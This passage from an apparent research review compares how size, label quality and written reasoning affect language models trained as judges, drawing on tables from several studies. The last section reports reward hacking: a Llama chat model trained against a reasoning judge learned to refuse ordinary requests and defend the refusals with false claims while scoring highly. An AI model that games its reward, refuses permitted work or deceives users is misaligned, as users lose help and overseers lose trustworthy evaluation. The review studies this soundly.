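| 7B | 100,000 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 13B | 3,500 | 80.6% | 78.9% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| 13B | 10,000 | 83.2% | 81.9% | 13.4% | 4.7% |
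| 13B | 30,000 | 84.4% | 83.0% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| 13B | 100,000 | 85.9% | 83.0% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| 33B | 3,500 | 85.4% | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 33B | 10,000 | 87.5% | 86.4% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| 33B | 30,000 | 88.8% | 87.3% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 33B | 100,000 | 90.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Size had a large effect. With only 3,500 examples, the 33B judge was more accurate and more consistent than the 7B judge with 100,000.

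But the smallest judge gained the most from extra labels. Going from 3,500 examples to 100,000 raised its consistency by 9.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the 33B judge, and cut its bias towards the first answer by more than a third. If the dataset's faulty labels made small judges inconsistent, adding more of them should not have had this effect. However, the 33B judge had less room to improve, and a 3B model might respond differently from a 7B one. The test pairs also resembled the training pairs, whereas JudgeLRM-3B's decline appeared on Sage.

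The 33B judge trained on all the data was also more consistent than GPT-4 (87.9% against 85.8%), while the 7B and 13B judges were less consistent than GPT-4. The 33B judge may have learned GPT-4's general standard without copying all of its sensitivity to order, as the hypothesis would suggest, or the 33B base model may already have been less sensitive to order. Zhu and colleagues give no consistency figures for the base models, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

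GPT-4's verdicts sometimes change with the order of the answers, so a fully consistent judge could match at most about 93% of them across both orders. A judge could exceed that only by reproducing GPT-4's inconsistency.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their final judges, which were trained with swapped copies and reference answers, on the human-labelled PandaLM benchmark. About half of the benchmark's tasks are of unfamiliar kinds.

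| Size | Agreement, JudgeLM test | F1, JudgeLM test | Agreement, PandaLM test | F1, PandaLM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 81.1% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 61.9% |
| 13B | 84.3% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| 33B | 89.0% | 82.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

The 33B judge's lead over the 7B judge in agreement was larger on the unfamiliar test (10.1 points) than on the familiar one (7.9), as the hypothesis predicts. Its lead in F1 was smaller on the unfamiliar test (7.8 points) than on the familiar one (10.4). The agreement result also reverses when measured as a relative reduction in disagreements, since the 33B judge had 42% fewer than the 7B judge on the familiar test but only 29% fewer on the unfamiliar one. These results do not clearly support the prediction.

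When the prompt included a reference answer, the larger judge's lead in agreement on the JudgeLM test shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2. Because a reference answer supplies some of the knowledge the smaller judge lacks, the larger judge's greater knowledge probably accounts for part of its lead. Its lead in consistency stayed at almost 8 points, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the smaller judge's inconsistency.

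Written reasoning can't explain either lead, because these judges gave their scores before their explanations. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 7B judge on 3,500 examples to explain before scoring, its consistency rose by only 0.9 points and its agreement fell slightly. Moving from 7B to 13B with the same number of examples added 5.5 points of consistency.

### Flex-Judge and filtered labels

In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their models on judgements from JudgeLRM-7B. They had JudgeLRM-7B judge the 100,000 JudgeLM training examples, kept the roughly 20,000 judgements whose scores matched the existing labels, and selected 1,000 of these with long reasoning. Keeping only the judgements that matched probably removed many random label errors, but it would have kept any bias that JudgeLRM-7B shared with GPT-4.

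They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and video as well as text. The training examples contained only text, but the tests that compared model sizes all used images or video.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tasks, correlation with human scores | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Image tasks, accuracy on pairs without ties | 65.0% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| Detecting false claims about images | 36.9% | 43.4% | 41.9% |
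| Visual reasoning | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| Image editing | 33.6% | 47.4% | 53.5% |
| Video generation | 42.9% | 44.8% | 47.3% |

The 7B judge beat the 3B judge on all six tests, by half a point to 14 points, so a gap between sizes can appear even when the labels have been filtered. The 3B judge has no text-only result, which rules out a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tests. The 32B results are harder to interpret because that model was trained with LoRA.

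Ko and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model but not the untrained 3B one. Their trained 3B judge beat the untrained 7B model on every one of the six tests except image editing. Unless the untrained 3B model was unusually good, training must have improved it. This is a useful contrast with JudgeLRM-3B because the training examples came from the same dataset. But Ko and colleagues used 1,000 filtered examples, while JudgeLRM-3B was trained on 100,000 unfiltered ones, and the training methods also differed.

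The number of training examples may matter as much as their quality. When Ko and colleagues trained a 7B judge on more examples, it improved on the JudgeLM and PandaLM tests but got worse on two image benchmarks. They attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. Forgetting could also explain why JudgeLRM-3B scored well on familiar tests but declined on Sage, even if no labels were faulty. It would explain the gap between the JudgeLRM judges only if the smaller one forgot more, which Ko and colleagues did not test.

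Reasoning before the verdict also helped on unfamiliar material. Ko and colleagues trained another 7B judge on the same examples, but with the verdict before the reasoning. The judge that reasoned first scored 48.6% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of image understanding, and the other scored 39.3%. On judging the safety of generated images, the scores were 57.5% and 28.4%. These results support the idea that reasoning first helps a judge generalise, but they don't show that it helps larger judges more.

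### Forum votes and reliance on style

Wang and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as scalar reward models. They used 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, with each pair labelled to favour the reply with more net votes. They trained each model for a single pass through the data with the same settings.

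Votes don't always reflect quality. In a separate experiment with a 7B model, Wang and colleagues removed the pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. Removing them improved results on every benchmark for pairs from Quora, another forum, but made little difference for pairs from Stack Exchange, where moderation is stricter. Cleaner labels evidently help when a source is noisy enough, but the experiment used only one model size, so we can't tell from it whether they help small models more.

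The effect of the forum training depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting answers that look good but are wrong, incomplete or off-topic | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Picking the correct answer in coding, maths, science and similar tasks | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, decline on some harder ones | Improved on all |
| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

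The middle row is the closest parallel to the JudgeLRM result. As training went on, the 7B model got worse at a coding test and at GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the 72B model improved on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that some abilities emerge only in larger models. The difference may come from prior knowledge rather than written reasoning, since a small model may not know enough science to see why one forum reply is better than another, and so may learn little that applies to new questions.

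These tests measured the Bradley-Terry loss, which also rises when a model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes. The 7B model's rising loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean it picked the wrong answer more often.

Style bias in GPT-4's labels and users' votes is probably part of the reason scores on the preference tests did not improve. Larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their scores on tests that favoured longer answers.

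To measure reliance on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the longer answer comes first half the time and the first answer wins half the time, then

φ = 2p − 1

where p is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. For example, labels that favour the longer answer in 60% of pairs give a phi of 0.2, and a model that picks it in 75% gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues' models depended on length more than their labels did, but this excess shrank with more parameters and more training.

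The order in which the models learned helps to explain this. Early in training, a model picked the labelled winner in 82% of pairs where the winner was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. Further training slowly raised the 57% figure and left the 82% figure roughly unchanged. These pairs were held out of training, so the model had not simply memorised the cases where the shorter response won. A judge that relies on length may therefore have learned too little rather than overfitted.

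When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model predicted human preferences better than the 7B model did, but it remained slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's labels. More training data still didn't improve the results, and they could not fully explain why.

They also fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training first. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of answers that look better than they are.

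| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B with forum training first | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 59.4% | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 64.0% | 70.7% | 77.0% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 65.5% | 72.4% | 78.1% |

Without the forum training, the 72B model led by 13 to 15 points on these misleading pairs. It led by only 0.2 to 2.1 points at predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Size therefore mattered more where the wrong answer looked better, as we would expect if smaller models rely more on shortcuts.

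Correcting for length and formatting reduced the lead on misleading pairs to about 4 points, so style probably accounts for much of the lead. However, the correction uses the test's own labels. If the wrong answers tend to be longer, the correction can raise any model's score, which also narrows the gap.

Other parts of the table count against the hypothesis. Faulty labels should widen the gap between sizes, but the gap was no larger with UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, than with HelpSteer2, which used trained annotators and quality checks. This comparison is inexact because the datasets differ in size. The forum training, which used millions of imperfect votes, also made the 7B model harder to mislead, raising it almost to the 72B model's level when HelpSteer2 was the fine-tuning data.

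### Newer answers, with correct labels

A judge can assess unfamiliar answers poorly even when its training labels are correct. Singh and colleagues paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, using olympiad-style maths problems and multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, all with solutions they could check. They trained two 8B models and a 24B model with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, or both.

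They divided the models that wrote the answers into weaker, mostly older ones and stronger, mostly newer ones to imitate the passage of time. The weaker models were right 17–26% of the time on the maths problems, and the stronger ones 42–50%.

Every judge trained on the weaker models' maths answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. This may be partly because stronger models' mistakes can be harder to spot. But retraining on the stronger models' answers consistently improved the results, so unfamiliarity with those answers was also part of the problem. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did fairly well on the weaker models' answers.

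The JudgeLRM judges faced a similar change between their training data and Sage's hard set, so poor results there don't necessarily mean that the training labels were bad. Greater size didn't fully protect judges in Singh and colleagues' experiment either, where the 24B judge declined along with the 8B ones.

*JudgeBench*, which also uses difficult questions with checkable answers, gives only limited evidence that larger judges are better. They did only modestly better on it, and fine-tuning helped an 8B model more than a 70B one, probably because the smaller model had more room to improve. Among the JudgeLRM judges, the larger models gained more.

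Larger models can be more sensitive to the order of the answers than smaller ones. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested prompted judges of answer safety and found that order affected some smaller judges less than larger ones. The untrained Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern on Sage's hard set. The larger models' advantage in JudgeLM's table may therefore be specific to the Vicuna models or to their training.

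### Judges that supervise other models

Liu, Yu and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of size and reasoning, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in March 2026. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to score answers from 0 to 9. The labels came from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, which was also the standard in the tests.

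Some judges learned to give a score directly. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows how well several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | None (prompted) | 41.7 |
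| 14B, no reasoning | Supervised, scores only | 87.8 |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 |

With reinforcement learning alone, as in JudgeLRM, doubling the judge's size added less than a point. Imitating the larger model's reasoning added 3.4 points for the 8B judge and 0.8 for the 4B judge, so the 8B judge may have been better able to use that reasoning. With so few test examples, some of that difference could be chance.

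Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on short, medium and long reasoning. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The judge with the shortest reasoning was trained on about a quarter fewer examples, which may account for part of its lower score.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge's scores as rewards to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. This is a demanding test because the chat models keep changing their answers to earn higher scores, and those answers can end up far from anything in the judge's training data. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores by exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

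| Judge used for training | How gpt-oss-120b's scores changed |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Rose at first, then fell sharply |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | Peaked higher than with the 1.7B judge without reasoning, then fell less sharply |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B, without imitation | Rose at first, then fell |

Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The 4B reasoning judge led to much better scores than the 14B judge without reasoning, even though its agreement on the held-out test was slightly lower. Judges with similar results on familiar examples can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, as the JudgeLRM judges did. The weaker result at 1.7B also fits the idea that reasoning protects a judge only if the model is capable enough.

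However, high-scoring answers could be bad. When Liu and colleagues read the answers from the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and justify the refusals with false claims. gpt-oss-120b also rated these answers highly, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

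The reasoning judges had learned to judge more like gpt-oss-120b, including its mistakes. The judges without reasoning had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so its scores exposed the reward hacking. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning and sufficient size help a judge apply what it has learned to unfamiliar answers. It can't show that they help a judge resist faulty labels, because gpt-oss-120b both supplied the labels and decided what counted as a correct score, so a judge that copied all of its errors would look perfect.
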